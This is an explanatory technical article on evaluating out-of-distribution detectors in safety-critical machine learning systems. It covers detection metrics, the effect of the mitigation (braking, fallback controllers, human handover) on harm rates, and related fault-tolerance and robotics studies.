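# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors together with the actions they trigger

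## The parts of a detect-and-mitigate pipeline

Machine-learning models tend to make more errors on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ from the training data through new content, changed conditions or deliberate manipulation. An OOD detector tries to recognise these inputs while the system is running. It gives each input or moment a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The mitigation is whatever the system does in response. For example, a car may brake, a backup controller may take over, or a remote operator may decide what happens next. The model, detector and mitigation form one pipeline, and whether anyone is harmed depends on all three.

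Most research has focused on detection. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) surveyed work on perception models, which estimate the surroundings from camera images and other sensor signals. They found that studies usually stop at raising a simple flag and do not investigate how the system should respond.

A 2026 recall shows why the mitigation step matters. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that on April 20 an empty Waymo robotaxi came upon an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) reports that in San Antonio the water swept an empty car into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to regulators, a car on a faster road could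 detect standing water and slow down but still fail to stop, so the fault they described was in the car's response rather than its detection.

### One image through the pipeline

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) includes a small driving-simulator example that contains every part of the pipeline. A car is driving along a city street when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. Suppose smoke washes out the camera image at that moment.

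The model, a neural network that recognises objects, draws a box around each pedestrian it finds. If a box overlaps a critical region in front of the car, the car brakes. In smoke, the network may draw no box. Meanwhile, the detector measures the contrast of the image and uses it as its score. If the contrast is below a fixed threshold, the detector raises an alarm. This triggers the mitigation, an emergency brake that stops the car regardless of what the network found. A second check raises an alarm when boxes suddenly appear between one frame and the next. The outcome is that the car has stopped short of the pedestrian, hit the pedestrian, or stopped in an empty street.

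A correct alarm does not determine which of these states results. Guerin and colleagues let their simulated car stop instantly. A real car needs distance to stop, so the same alarm could come too late. A missed alarm can also be harmless. In one smoke-filled frame that they print, the network made no pedestrian-detection error, so no intervention was needed.

The order of the steps can vary. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The checks that need only the image and flight data run before the model, and an image that fails one of them never reaches the model. The check that needs the model's internal values runs after it.

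### Three kinds of OOD input

The first kind is an input from a new class, which the model has no label for. The 2024 survey by Ferreira and colleagues gives the example of a network that learned to label street scenes from a dataset without a class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, any label the network gives it is wrong.

Changed conditions, such as fog, night, a blurred lens or sensor noise, alter how things look but leave the classes the same. The literature calls this covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a model trained only on images from clear days may not recognise a stop sign in fog, even though the correct label hasn't changed.

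Adversarial inputs are deliberately designed to make a model fail. For example, black lines painted on a road can make a driving model detect a lane that isn't there.

Researchers divide these categories differently. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, count five types, because they separate mild noise from other shifts, and both from sensor failures so severe that the image becomes meaningless. Dario and colleagues class adversarial attacks separately from OOD data, as a source of errors on inputs that otherwise resemble the training set. Some cases are hard to classify, such as an overturned truck, which belongs to a known class but is in an unfamiliar position.

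Engineers also specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to work, and it need not match the training data. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its design domain, while a rare sign that appears in only a few training images can be inside the domain and still be OOD for the model. A dataset can also include images from outside the domain. When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images against the domain they had specified, only about 64% fell inside it. An OOD input also doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong output, since models get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong.

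### Scores, thresholds and the standard metrics

Some detectors compute their score from the input alone, for example by measuring how accurately an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it) reconstructs the image. Others store the internal activations that the model's layers produce on training data and measure how far a new input's activations are from them. A third group uses the model's output, most simply the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier gives to the class it chooses. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) made this score the standard point of comparison, but cautioned that the probability alone is a misleading measure of confidence.

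A detector raises an alarm when an input's score crosses a threshold. If high scores mean "unfamiliar", a higher threshold lets more OOD inputs through without an alarm, and a lower one causes more alarms on familiar inputs. Two rates measure this tradeoff. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of OOD inputs that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that do.

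Take an invented test with 20 OOD images and 100 familiar ones, where the detector gives only three different scores:

| Score | OOD images | Familiar images |
|---|---|---|
| High | 14 | 2 |
| Middle | 5 | 18 |
| Low | 1 | 80 |

If the threshold lets only high scores raise an alarm, recall is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and the false positive rate is 2%. Lowering it so that middle scores also raise an alarm increases recall to 95% and the false positive rate to 20%. The detector's false positive rate at 95% recall, which papers shorten to FPR95, is therefore 20%.

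The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. The test has 20 × 100 = 2,000 such pairs. The OOD image scores higher in 1,772 of them and ties in 198, so the AUROC is (1,772 + 99) / 2,000, or about 0.94. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

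Even with an AUROC of 0.94, this detector flags one familiar image in five at 95% recall. Published results show the same pattern. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) reports both metrics, and in one of its text-classification tests a detector with an AUROC of 95.1% had a false positive rate of 12.5% at 95% recall. False alarms are a bigger problem when OOD inputs are rare. If one image in a thousand is OOD in use, the invented detector would raise about 2,000 false alarms and about 10 correct ones in 10,000 images. A deployed system has to run at a particular threshold, which the AUROC does not specify.

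Papers also differ in which class they count as positive, which affects comparisons between them. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts familiar images as positives, so its "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of OOD images the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. In the invented test, the higher threshold accepts 98% of the familiar images and misses 6 of the 20 OOD images, so the false positive rate is 30% under this convention, compared with 20% under the other.

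### What can follow an alarm

The 2024 survey by Ferreira and colleagues lists the mitigations available to a system that perceives its surroundings through machine learning. Each mitigation requires certain conditions, which the alarm does not create.

The most common mitigation is to switch to a simpler controller, usually with the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of them is in control. An automatic switch is a fallback, and it works only if the safe controller takes over while the situation is still recoverable. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the exact condition for a rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as it can. The rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed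 v with maximum deceleration a, so the backup must take over while the nearest obstacle is farther away than that. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres, so an alarm 20 metres from the obstacle comes too late to avoid a collision, even if the alarm is correct. The backup must also work without the faulty perception model, which Ferreira and colleagues point out is hard to arrange in a car that has no other way of recognising a pedestrian.

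An emergency stop requires less from the software, but the vehicle still needs room to brake and somewhere safe to stop, which rules out a motorway lane.

Handing over to a person requires someone who is free and has time to understand the situation. Ferreira and colleagues consider it hazardous when events demand a fast reaction. Too many simultaneous requests can also overwhelm the staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled in traffic. The company said this was because they were all sending requests to its control centre at once for help crossing intersections with dead traffic lights. SFist reports that the staff could not keep up.

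To repair an input, the system must identify what is wrong with it. Different algorithms remove haze, remove noise, and fill in missing patches of an image, and an alarm alone doesn't indicate which to run. Enough of the scene must also have survived for the repair to recover it. A backup sensor avoids that problem if the fault hasn't affected it too and the system has the extra time and energy to use it. Neither method helps much with new classes, because the model still has no label for the dog in a sharper picture.

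Other options in the survey include falling back on a broader label, such as "vehicle" when the system cannot tell a car from a truck. Developers can also store flagged inputs for retraining, which helps later versions but not a car that is already approaching a pedestrian.

Few detector studies test any of this. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) evaluates a monitor for a robot-control model, but acknowledges that it tests neither a supervisor nor a fallback, and notes that aborting or repeating an action does not recover the task. Treating a detector's score as a measure of harm avoided relies on the perfect-mitigation assumption, which is that every correct alarm prevents the harm and no alarm causes any.

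### Safety and availability

Guerin and colleagues distinguish two goals for a monitored system, safety and availability. Safety is the absence of hazardous situations. Availability is the system's ability to perform its mission, which for a robotaxi means taking passengers to their destinations.

If a detector raises an alarm on every input and the car stops on every alarm, the detector's recall is 100% and the car never drives into anyone. Judged on safety alone, this system is excellent, apart from the risk of being hit from behind. But the car never reaches its destination, so its availability is zero. Switching the detector off restores availability but leaves every original hazard in place. Useful detectors lie somewhere between these extremes, and much of their downside comes from needless interventions, as *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) observes of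 perception in cars.

A monitor that prevents accidents can also make the system much less available. In the simulated street, Guerin and colleagues ran 53 trials with faults such as smoke, rain and sun flare injected into the camera image. Without the monitor, 15% of the trials ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of those accidents and cut availability by 80%. Part of that loss occurred because the experiment kept a car stopped until the end of the trial once it had braked. A car that could look again and drive on would lose less. Even so, the accident figures alone give a very incomplete idea of what this monitor does.

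Waymo's fleet may have erred in both directions, first stopping too readily and then not readily enough. SFist suggests that the cars' habit of slowing for water without stopping was an over-correction, because earlier generations had stopped in traffic for small puddles. That is the outlet's inference, and its evidence for the puddle stops is a video posted to Reddit, but such an over-correction is plausible.

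False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability when people are part of the mitigation. They may teach operators to disregard alerts, according to *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and operators with that habit will ignore correct alarms too.

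## The assumption that every alarm ends safely

A detector's recall depends only on which inputs raise an alarm. If the detector flags a smoke-filled image and the car still hits the pedestrian, recall is the same as if the car had stopped. Using recall to measure safety therefore assumes perfect mitigation, especially since evaluations usually count false alarms only as lost work.

Guerin and colleagues make this assumption explicit with return functions, which score what follows a prediction. They show that the common way of evaluating a classifier's monitor amounts to giving an input a safety score of 0 if the model is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise, regardless of what the system does after an alarm. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 images wrong and the monitor flags 15 of those 20. The average safety score is 0.80 without the monitor and 0.95 with it. Dividing the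 gain of 0.15 by the model's error rate of 0.20 gives 75%, which is the monitor's recall.

Convenience partly explains this. Ferreira and colleagues describe detectors as generic modules that researchers can often test on a labelled dataset, apart from the rest of the system. Most of the studies they survey only raise a flag, so there is usually no mitigation to test. Yet the survey's first requirement for a safety monitor is that the system never reaches a dangerous state, and recall alone can't establish that.

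### The harm rate of a pipeline

A simple formula shows what recall leaves out. It needs five quantities, all measured over whole runs, such as car journeys or robot tasks:

- h is the share of runs that are hazardous, meaning that they would end in harm with the detector and mitigation switched off.
- d is the chance that the detector raises an alarm in a hazardous run.
- s is the chance that the mitigation then prevents the harm.
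- a is the chance of an alarm in a run that would have ended safely without it.
- q is the chance that the mitigation causes harm after such a needless alarm.

A hazardous run ends safely only if the detector raises an alarm and the mitigation works, which has a probability of ds. The share of all runs that are hazardous and still end in harm is therefore h(1 − ds). In the remaining runs, harm requires a needless alarm followed by a mitigation that does damage, which has a probability of aq. Adding the two gives:

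Harm rate = h(1 − ds) + (1 − h)aq

Under perfect mitigation, s = 1 and q = 0, so the formula reduces to h(1 − d). This no longer includes the false alarm rate, so the detector with the highest recall always ranks as the safest, however often it raises false alarms.

The pipeline's hazard coverage is ds, where d is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm in a hazardous run and s is the probability that the response succeeds given an alarm. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of failure for a simulated car. Either the monitor misses the obstacle, with probability 1 − d, or it detects the obstacle and brakes but the car still crashes, with probability d(1 − s). An alarm that comes too late counts towards d but lowers s. Because s is conditional on an alarm, coverage equals ds even though d and s usually depend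 on each other.

Detector papers rarely report these quantities. Recall on a set of OOD images is only a stand-in for d, because many OOD images lead to no harm and some familiar ones do. The false positive rate on images is an even worse stand-in for a. In one of the tests by Terrosi and colleagues, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.5% of simulation steps. The simulation ran at 10 steps per second, so there was one false alarm every 20 seconds of driving on average. Even if the alarms came in clusters, many journeys would include at least one.

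### A worked example

In this example, 1% of 100,000 runs are hazardous, and without a monitor all 1,000 of those end in harm. Detector A has d = 0.95 and a = 0.10. Detector B, with d = 0.80 and a = 0.01, misses more hazards but raises far fewer needless alarms. The table compares perfect mitigation with mitigation that works 60% of the time (s = 0.6) and causes harm after 2% of needless alarms (q = 0.02).

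| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms with perfect mitigation | 50 | 200 |
| Harms left in hazardous runs, s = 0.6 | 430 | 520 |
| Harms from needless alarms, q = 0.02 | 198 | about 20 |
| Total with imperfect mitigation | 628 | about 540 |

With perfect mitigation, A looks four times as safe as B. With imperfect mitigation, B is safer.

This reversal comes from A's needless alarms, which number 9,900 compared with 990 for B. The failures in hazardous runs shrink A's lead from 150 fewer harms than B to 90 fewer, but A would still be ahead if needless alarms were harmless. Since A saves 90 more runs through its higher recall but raises 8,910 more needless alarms, the two detectors are equally safe when q is 90 / 8,910, or about 1%, and B is safer when q is higher.

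If q is high enough, A is worse than having no monitor. A's correct alarms save 570 runs, so its 9,900 needless alarms cancel that benefit when q reaches 570 / 9,900, or about 5.8%. For B, this happens when q reaches about 48%.

These limits are much lower when hazards are rare. If one run in 1,000 is hazardous, A's correct alarms save 57 runs, while the number of needless alarms barely changes. A is then worse than no monitor once q exceeds about 0.6%, and B becomes better than A at about 0.1%. For a monitor to help a mature system with few hazards, its mitigation must therefore do damage less often.

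The formula also counts every harm equally, although a rear-end collision caused by needless braking may do less damage than hitting a pedestrian. If each harm from a needless alarm counts half as much as the others, the detectors practically tie, with A scoring 529 and B about 530. Reasonable people who weigh the harms differently could therefore choose different detectors from the same test results.

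The failures that s implies in hazardous runs are at least plausible for a simulated car, since A's hazard coverage in the example is 0.57 and Terrosi and colleagues measured values between 0.54 and 0.76. The 2% for q is a guess, because their experiment doesn't let false alarms cause crashes and so gives no figure for it. They do note that a vehicle that brakes hard can be hit from behind, and that this happens often in road tests of some autonomous vehicles.

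### Coverage in fault-tolerant computing

Engineers who designed fault-tolerant computers faced the same problem in the 1960s. Their machines carried spare parts, but a spare helps only if the computer detects the failure and switches to the spare correctly. Bobbio (1990), in *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems*, credits an IBM group that included Willard Bouricius with pioneering the mathematical analysis. The group reduced the recovery process to one number, the coverage factor, which they defined as the probability of surviving a failure without irreparable damage. Bouricius, Carter and colleagues (1971) summarized four years of the work in *Reliability Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computers*. Bavuso (1979), in *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems*, traces the concept of coverage to a 1967 report by Roth and colleagues.

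According to Bobbio, the IBM group showed that coverage has a remarkable influence on reliability. Suppose a part and its spare each have a 1% chance of failing during a mission. If the switch to the spare always works, the system fails only when both parts fail, with a probability of 0.01%. If the switch works 95% of the time, that probability rises to about 0.06%, or six times as high. A second spare would hardly help, because failed switches alone cause system failure in 0.05% of missions.

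Bavuso, who worked at NASA, divided coverage into three steps. The system has to detect the fault, isolate it to a replaceable unit, and recover by replacing hardware or correcting software. Analysts usually treated a failure at any step as a failure of the whole system. Such failures mattered because NASA expected flight-control computers to need a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per flight.

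Bavuso found, counterintuitively, that adding two memory modules to the original eight increased the calculated probability of system failure in a reliability model of a flight computer with 10 processors. He explained that the model treated any second fault during a recovery as fatal, and more hardware meant more faults could occur in that interval. He added that a less strict assumption would favour the extra memory. Whether the extra memory raised or lowered the calculated probability of failure therefore depended on an assumption about recovery, much as the ranking of A and B depends on the assumed mitigation.

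Recovery itself could also do harm. Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, modelled events that interfere with recovery. They found that responding to a detected error by attempting transient recovery, which treats the fault as temporary, can make a system less reliable.

Engineers measure coverage by injecting faults into a working system and recording what happens. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, did this with Delta-4, a prototype distributed computer. They recorded undetected errors separately from detected errors that still led to failure. Some of the undetected errors apparently did no damage. Counting these as missed hazards would underestimate the system's safety, so h in the formula counts only runs that would end in harm.

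Arlat and colleagues treat coverage as a function of time, C(t), the probability that the system has responded as required by time t after the fault. The curve may level off below 1, since some faults never get the right response. When an experiment ends, it can't distinguish a late response from one that would never come, so its estimate of final coverage tends to be too low. They also stress that engineers can learn little about a system's reliability from coverage until they combine it with the rate at which faults occur. The harm formula includes that rate as h.

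This older notion of coverage corresponds to hazard coverage, ds, and so to the first term of the harm formula. It is unrelated to "coverage" in work on selective prediction, which means the acceptance rate. Terrosi and colleagues apply the older notion to cars, calculating the accident rate as the rate of hazardous situations multiplied by one minus the coverage. Their formula has no second term for harm from needless alarms.

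Terrosi and colleagues also found that a monitor's coverage depends on the system it monitors. Their monitor used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. They paired it with five successive versions of a neural network that was learning to drive. Averaged over four levels of traffic, the second version crashed about 0.60 times per kilometre without the monitor, and the fifth about 0.42 times. With the monitor, the fifth version crashed more often (0.174 times per kilometre) than the second (0.154). They explain that further training had removed many of the mistakes the monitor could correct, and a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for it.

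Applying the coverage measured on the second version to the fifth would have given a prediction of about 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% too low. The simulated cars were far more dangerous than any real product, and the researchers present their figures only as proof that the effect can occur. That possibility is reason enough not to apply a measured value of s or ds to a retrained model without checking it.

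### Grades of realism

Evaluations can relax the perfect-mitigation assumption to different degrees. The table orders them from least to most realistic in how they treat the mitigation.

| Grade | How the evaluation decides what happened | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm equals safety | A correct alarm counts as harm avoided | Mitigation always works and never does damage |
| Fixed price per alarm | Every alarm costs the same amount | The cost is the same in every situation |
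| Outcome computed from labels | Correct labels reveal how good the system's final choice was | The labels capture everything that matters, and nothing changes in response |
| Simulation with an idealised action | A simulator plays out the run, and the action works at once | The real action would be as quick and reliable |
| Simulation with a realistic action | The action takes time and can fail | The simulator resembles the real world |
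| Field data | Records show what happened in real use | The records include enough rare events |

Assigning every alarm the same penalty adds almost no work, since it requires only the number of alarms. In the worked example, A raises 10,850 alarms and B raises 1,790. Even if every correct alarm prevents the harm, B becomes the better choice when the penalty per alarm exceeds about 1.7% of that harm. A fixed penalty may suit requests to a remote operator who spends a minute on each one. It suits braking less well, because the harm from a sudden stop depends on the traffic behind the car.

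Work on selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer, often remains at the lowest grade even when it weighs errors by severity. Guerin and colleagues point out that the usual measures let researchers choose how heavily to weigh each error on the inputs the model accepts. The measures cannot account for harm from rejecting an input that the model would have handled correctly.

Guerin and colleagues' test of drone emergency landings shows how much can change when outcomes come from labels. When a drone loses track of its position, a neural network searches an aerial image for a safe landing zone. A monitor then re-examines each candidate at full resolution and rejects it if it seems to contain a road or building. If no candidate remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The researchers tested this on 420 images, most with added disturbances such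 as fog or motion blur.

The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when it was scored on its ability to reject unsafe candidates. The researchers then used the correct labels to compare the landing zones that the drone would have chosen with and without the monitor. By this measure, which required no flights, the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard. The reduction was smaller because rejecting a good zone can leave the drone without a safe alternative. On some images, the monitor made the landing more dangerous. The first score does not count this harm from needless alarms.

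A simulator adds the passage of time. In the pedestrian test by the same researchers, scoring the monitor against labels made it look much better than the simulation's accident and availability figures did. In the label-based scoring, the monitor caught about 76% of the object-detection errors and reduced availability by only 6.5%, compared with 80% in the simulation. The two evaluations differ in realism, but they also count different things, because an object-detection error often causes no accident. The simulation still idealised the action, because the car stopped instantly.

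Terrosi and colleagues simulated braking more realistically. They first recorded each journey without the monitor. If the car crashed, they replayed the journey and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds, so an alarm could come too late or the car could fail to stop. They recorded earlier alarms but didn't let them slow the car. This kept an early false alarm from changing the journey and preventing the crash by accident, but it also set q to zero. Their treatment of s was therefore realistic, while their treatment of q was idealised. Readers of such studies need to check both, because "simulation" can describe either treatment.

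Simulations can reveal problems that offline tests on stored data miss. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and colleagues in which several safety violations appeared in simulation but not in offline tests. However, a simulator may leave out real-world threats, and simulating the braking realistically doesn't make up for unrealistic street scenes. A test on real images can be more informative about the detector, even if it is less informative about the action.

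Field data avoid the gap between simulation and reality but have other problems. The correct answer is usually unavailable while the system is operating, so Ferreira and colleagues say that developers must record the sensor data and label them afterwards. Terrosi and colleagues note that accidents are also too rare for road tests alone to prove that a self-driving car meets a very strict safety target. When a car brakes and nothing happens, the record may not show whether braking prevented a collision or the road was clear all along. Field data can still provide direct evidence that a mitigation failed, as in the Waymo recall, where a car detected water and still drove into it, but a few such cases don't show how often the mitigation works.

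### When perfect mitigation is a fair simplification

The assumption matters little when researchers compare detectors early in development at a fixed false alarm rate. If two detectors have the same a and use the same mitigation, the second term of the formula is the same for both, so their harm rates differ by hs times the difference in d. The detector with the higher recall is safer for any s above zero, although assuming perfect mitigation exaggerates its lead. A detector with both higher recall and fewer needless alarms is also better whatever the values of s and q. The ranking becomes uncertain when one detector catches more hazards and the other raises fewer needless alarms, as in the worked example.

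This reasoning assumes that s is the same for both detectors, which may not be true if one raises its alarms earlier. Suppose needless alarms do no harm and the mitigation works after 60% of A's correct alarms but 72% of B's. A then prevents harm in 57.0% of hazardous runs and B in 57.6%, so B is slightly safer even though its recall is 15 percentage points lower.

Assuming perfect mitigation also gives a lower limit on the harm rate. No real mitigation can bring the rate below h(1 − d), because it never acts in the hazardous runs that the detector misses. If a developer can tolerate only 100 harms in the example's 100,000 runs, B is ruled out, since it would leave 200 even with perfect mitigation. A would leave 50, but that only makes it worth testing with a real mitigation. To stay within 100 harms, A would need s to be at least about 0.95, even if its needless alarms never did any harm.

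The assumption can be close to the truth when stopping is safe and causes little delay. Ferreira and colleagues describe a mobile robot platform in a factory that must not collide with people. A laser measures the distance to any obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the robot's braking distance. If the robot moves slowly on a flat floor and nothing follows closely behind it, braking will nearly always work and an unnecessary stop will delay the robot by only a few seconds. A car on a motorway or a drone above a city has no comparable safe state, so an evaluation there needs measured values for both s and q.

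## What the detector should be scored against

An alarm can prevent harm only in a hazardous run. Most evaluations don't record which runs are hazardous, so they score the detector against a simpler label. Detector studies usually label each input by whether it was OOD, and a smaller group labels it by whether the model was wrong. The label determines which alarms count as correct, so a detector can do well under one label and badly under another.

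### Three labels for one crossing

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing on a winter morning. Its model learned to recognise pedestrians from images taken on clear days. The table gives four versions of this scene and what happens in each if no alarm interrupts the car.

| Version | Was the input OOD? | Was the model wrong? | Does the run end in harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog covers the crossing, but the model finds the pedestrian and the car stops | Yes | No | No |
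| The air is clear, and the model misses someone walking away along the pavement | No | Yes | No |
| The air is clear, and the model misses someone on the crossing | No | Yes | Yes |
| The air is clear and the model finds the pedestrian, but the car slides on black ice | No | No | Yes |

A detector that matches the OOD label perfectly raises its only alarm in the first version, where the car was going to stop anyway. A detector that recognises every model error raises an alarm in the second and third versions, but only the alarm in the third can prevent harm. Neither detector raises an alarm on the ice. The labels agree in simpler cases, such as when fog hides the pedestrian and the car drives on. An OOD benchmark is a good proxy for safety to the extent that real inputs resemble that case.

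The first two labels describe a single image, while the third describes a whole run. If the model misses the pedestrian in one image and finds them in the next, a tenth of a second later, it has made an error, but the car can still stop.

### How many errors a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call an input out-of-model-scope (OMS) for a model if that model gets it wrong. Different models usually make different errors, so their OMS inputs usually differ even when the OOD labels are the same. The researchers argue that OOD detection is only a proxy for detecting errors, and they tested how good a proxy it is.

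They started with three standard image collections: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs of objects and animals, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. They paired each collection with nine OOD datasets. Three had new classes, three had brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three had adversarial attacks. They tested two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, on each of the resulting 27 OOD datasets, for a total of 54 scenarios.

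The first experiment simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the labels to reject every OOD image and accept every familiar one. The researchers then measured recall, the share of the model's errors that the detector rejected. Images from new classes are the most favourable case, because every answer the model gives for them is wrong. Even in those 18 scenarios, median recall was below 0.93, so typically more than 7% of the errors got through, all of them on familiar images. Recall was lower still for altered images and adversarial attacks.

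The size of this gap depends on the mix of images. Their ResNet misclassified 6.3% of familiar images on CIFAR-10. At that error rate, a perfect OOD detector tested on 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 from new classes would catch 10,000 errors and miss 630, for a recall of 94%. If only one image in 100 came from a new class, the same detector would catch 100 errors per 10,000 images and miss about 624, for a recall of 14%. The benchmark result probably understates the problem for systems that rarely meet new classes.

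The perfect detector also rejected correct answers. This can't happen with new classes, but it was common with the other kinds of OOD input. The ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. The experiment used a factor of 3. By these figures, rejecting every brightened image and accepting every original would catch about 88% of the model's errors, but 55% of the rejected answers would be correct.

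The same figures make it hard to say where OOD begins. At a factor of 2, the images look different, but the model still gets four in five right. Guérin and colleagues see no objective place to draw the boundary and consider only the training images unambiguously familiar.

The second experiment compared six real detectors. Two of them, Mahalanobis and Outside-the-Box, use the model's internal activations. The other four use its outputs: the maximum softmax probability, an "energy" score, and a version of each with ReAct, a technique that clips unusually high activations. The results depended on whether the researchers scored the detectors on catching model errors or OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall of model errors, but not of OOD inputs. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see when the researchers scored errors. Outside-the-Box has no threshold to set, but the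 researchers gave the others the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall. That choice may explain part of the difference in recall.

Scoring a detector on how well it catches the model's errors also suggests a way to build a better one. A ResNet misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and a detector that learns what is normal from all 50,000 treats those errors as normal too. Removing such images before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised its mean recall of errors across the 54 scenarios from 0.75 to 0.77, a small but statistically clear gain, while its mean precision stayed at 0.68.

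*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) similarly proposes rejecting the images that the model gets wrong and keeping those it gets right, whatever dataset they come from.

### What the two gaps do to a mitigation

An OOD detector raises no alarm when the model is wrong on a familiar input, so the mitigation never starts. If the error leads to harm, it lowers d, the chance of an alarm in a hazardous run. Such errors can happen without any change in the world. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out that a model can fail on rare inputs simply because its finite training set contained too few of them.

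When the model is right on an OOD input, an alarm starts a mitigation that replaces the correct answer, perhaps with a stop or a cruder controller. Such alarms usually add to the needless alarms, a, and the damage they do depends on q. A developer can make this gap less harmful by choosing a gentler mitigation, such as slowing down and taking another image. This doesn't help with the first gap, because even a gentle mitigation needs an alarm to start it.

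Replacing OOD labels with error labels solves both of these problems, but it still doesn't distinguish errors that cause harm from errors that don't. Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge the competence of the whole robot, since the model is only one component. They add that it is often unclear what a result on a test set of new classes means for a robot in use.

Researchers who monitor a stream of data for gradual change make a similar distinction. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful only if it raises the model's average loss too far above its normal level. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) warns that some methods also react to shifts that don't reduce performance, which gives them a high false positive rate. In both papers, a shift can count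 as harmful because it worsens the model's performance, even if nobody is hurt.

### OOD alarms and dropped boxes

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, makes the choice of label harder. A robot arm has no list of known classes to compare a situation with. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, set out several definitions of "unknown". The strictest counts everything the agent did not meet in training, which is attractive for safety but allows no generalisation. The others depend on similarity to training, and differ in what they compare:

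- single states, such as the positions of the arm and the box at one moment
- whole trajectories
- the process that produces the states, for example by checking how well a model of the training environment predicts the next one
- the context, such as the friction in the robot's joints
- the meaning of the situation
- the expected future reward
- the task itself

These definitions can classify the same case differently. A robot arm that was trained to pick up boxes will encounter unfamiliar states when it has to throw them, even if nothing in its environment has changed.

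The researchers trained a simulated arm to lift a box from a table and move it to a target, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 test episodes. They then ran 100 episodes with each of five changes: the box was twice as large in each dimension, 20 times as heavy, replaced by a sphere, placed near the edge of the table, or moving at 0.25 metres per second. They counted an episode as dangerous if the object fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

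Task success was a poor guide to danger. With the heavy box, the arm succeeded in 82 episodes, but 30 episodes were dangerous, so at least 12 were both successful and dangerous. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* scores its monitor only against task failure, which gives no credit for warning of danger in episodes like these.

Haider and colleagues tested three detectors. S-KNN measures the distance from the current state to the training states, LSTM predicts several steps ahead and measures the error, and PEDM predicts the next state from the current state and action. The OOD label marks every step in a changed environment as OOD. Scored against this label, the detectors performed almost equally, with average AUROCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90. An alarm counts as correct under this label in all 500 changed episodes, although 302 of them had no dangerous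 drop.

To find out when an alarm would have been useful, the researchers tested a fallback that stopped the arm. They replayed each dangerous episode from the same starting conditions and stopped the arm one step before the drop, then two, and so on until the drop no longer happened. On average, the arm had to stop 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change. They then set each detector's threshold using familiar data and counted an alarm as timely if it came early enough for stopping the arm to prevent the drop. The table gives the results for PEDM, which did best on average.

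| Change | Dangerous episodes out of 100 | Preventable by stopping | AUROC under the OOD label | Timely alarms in dangerous episodes | Alarms in the other episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big box | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
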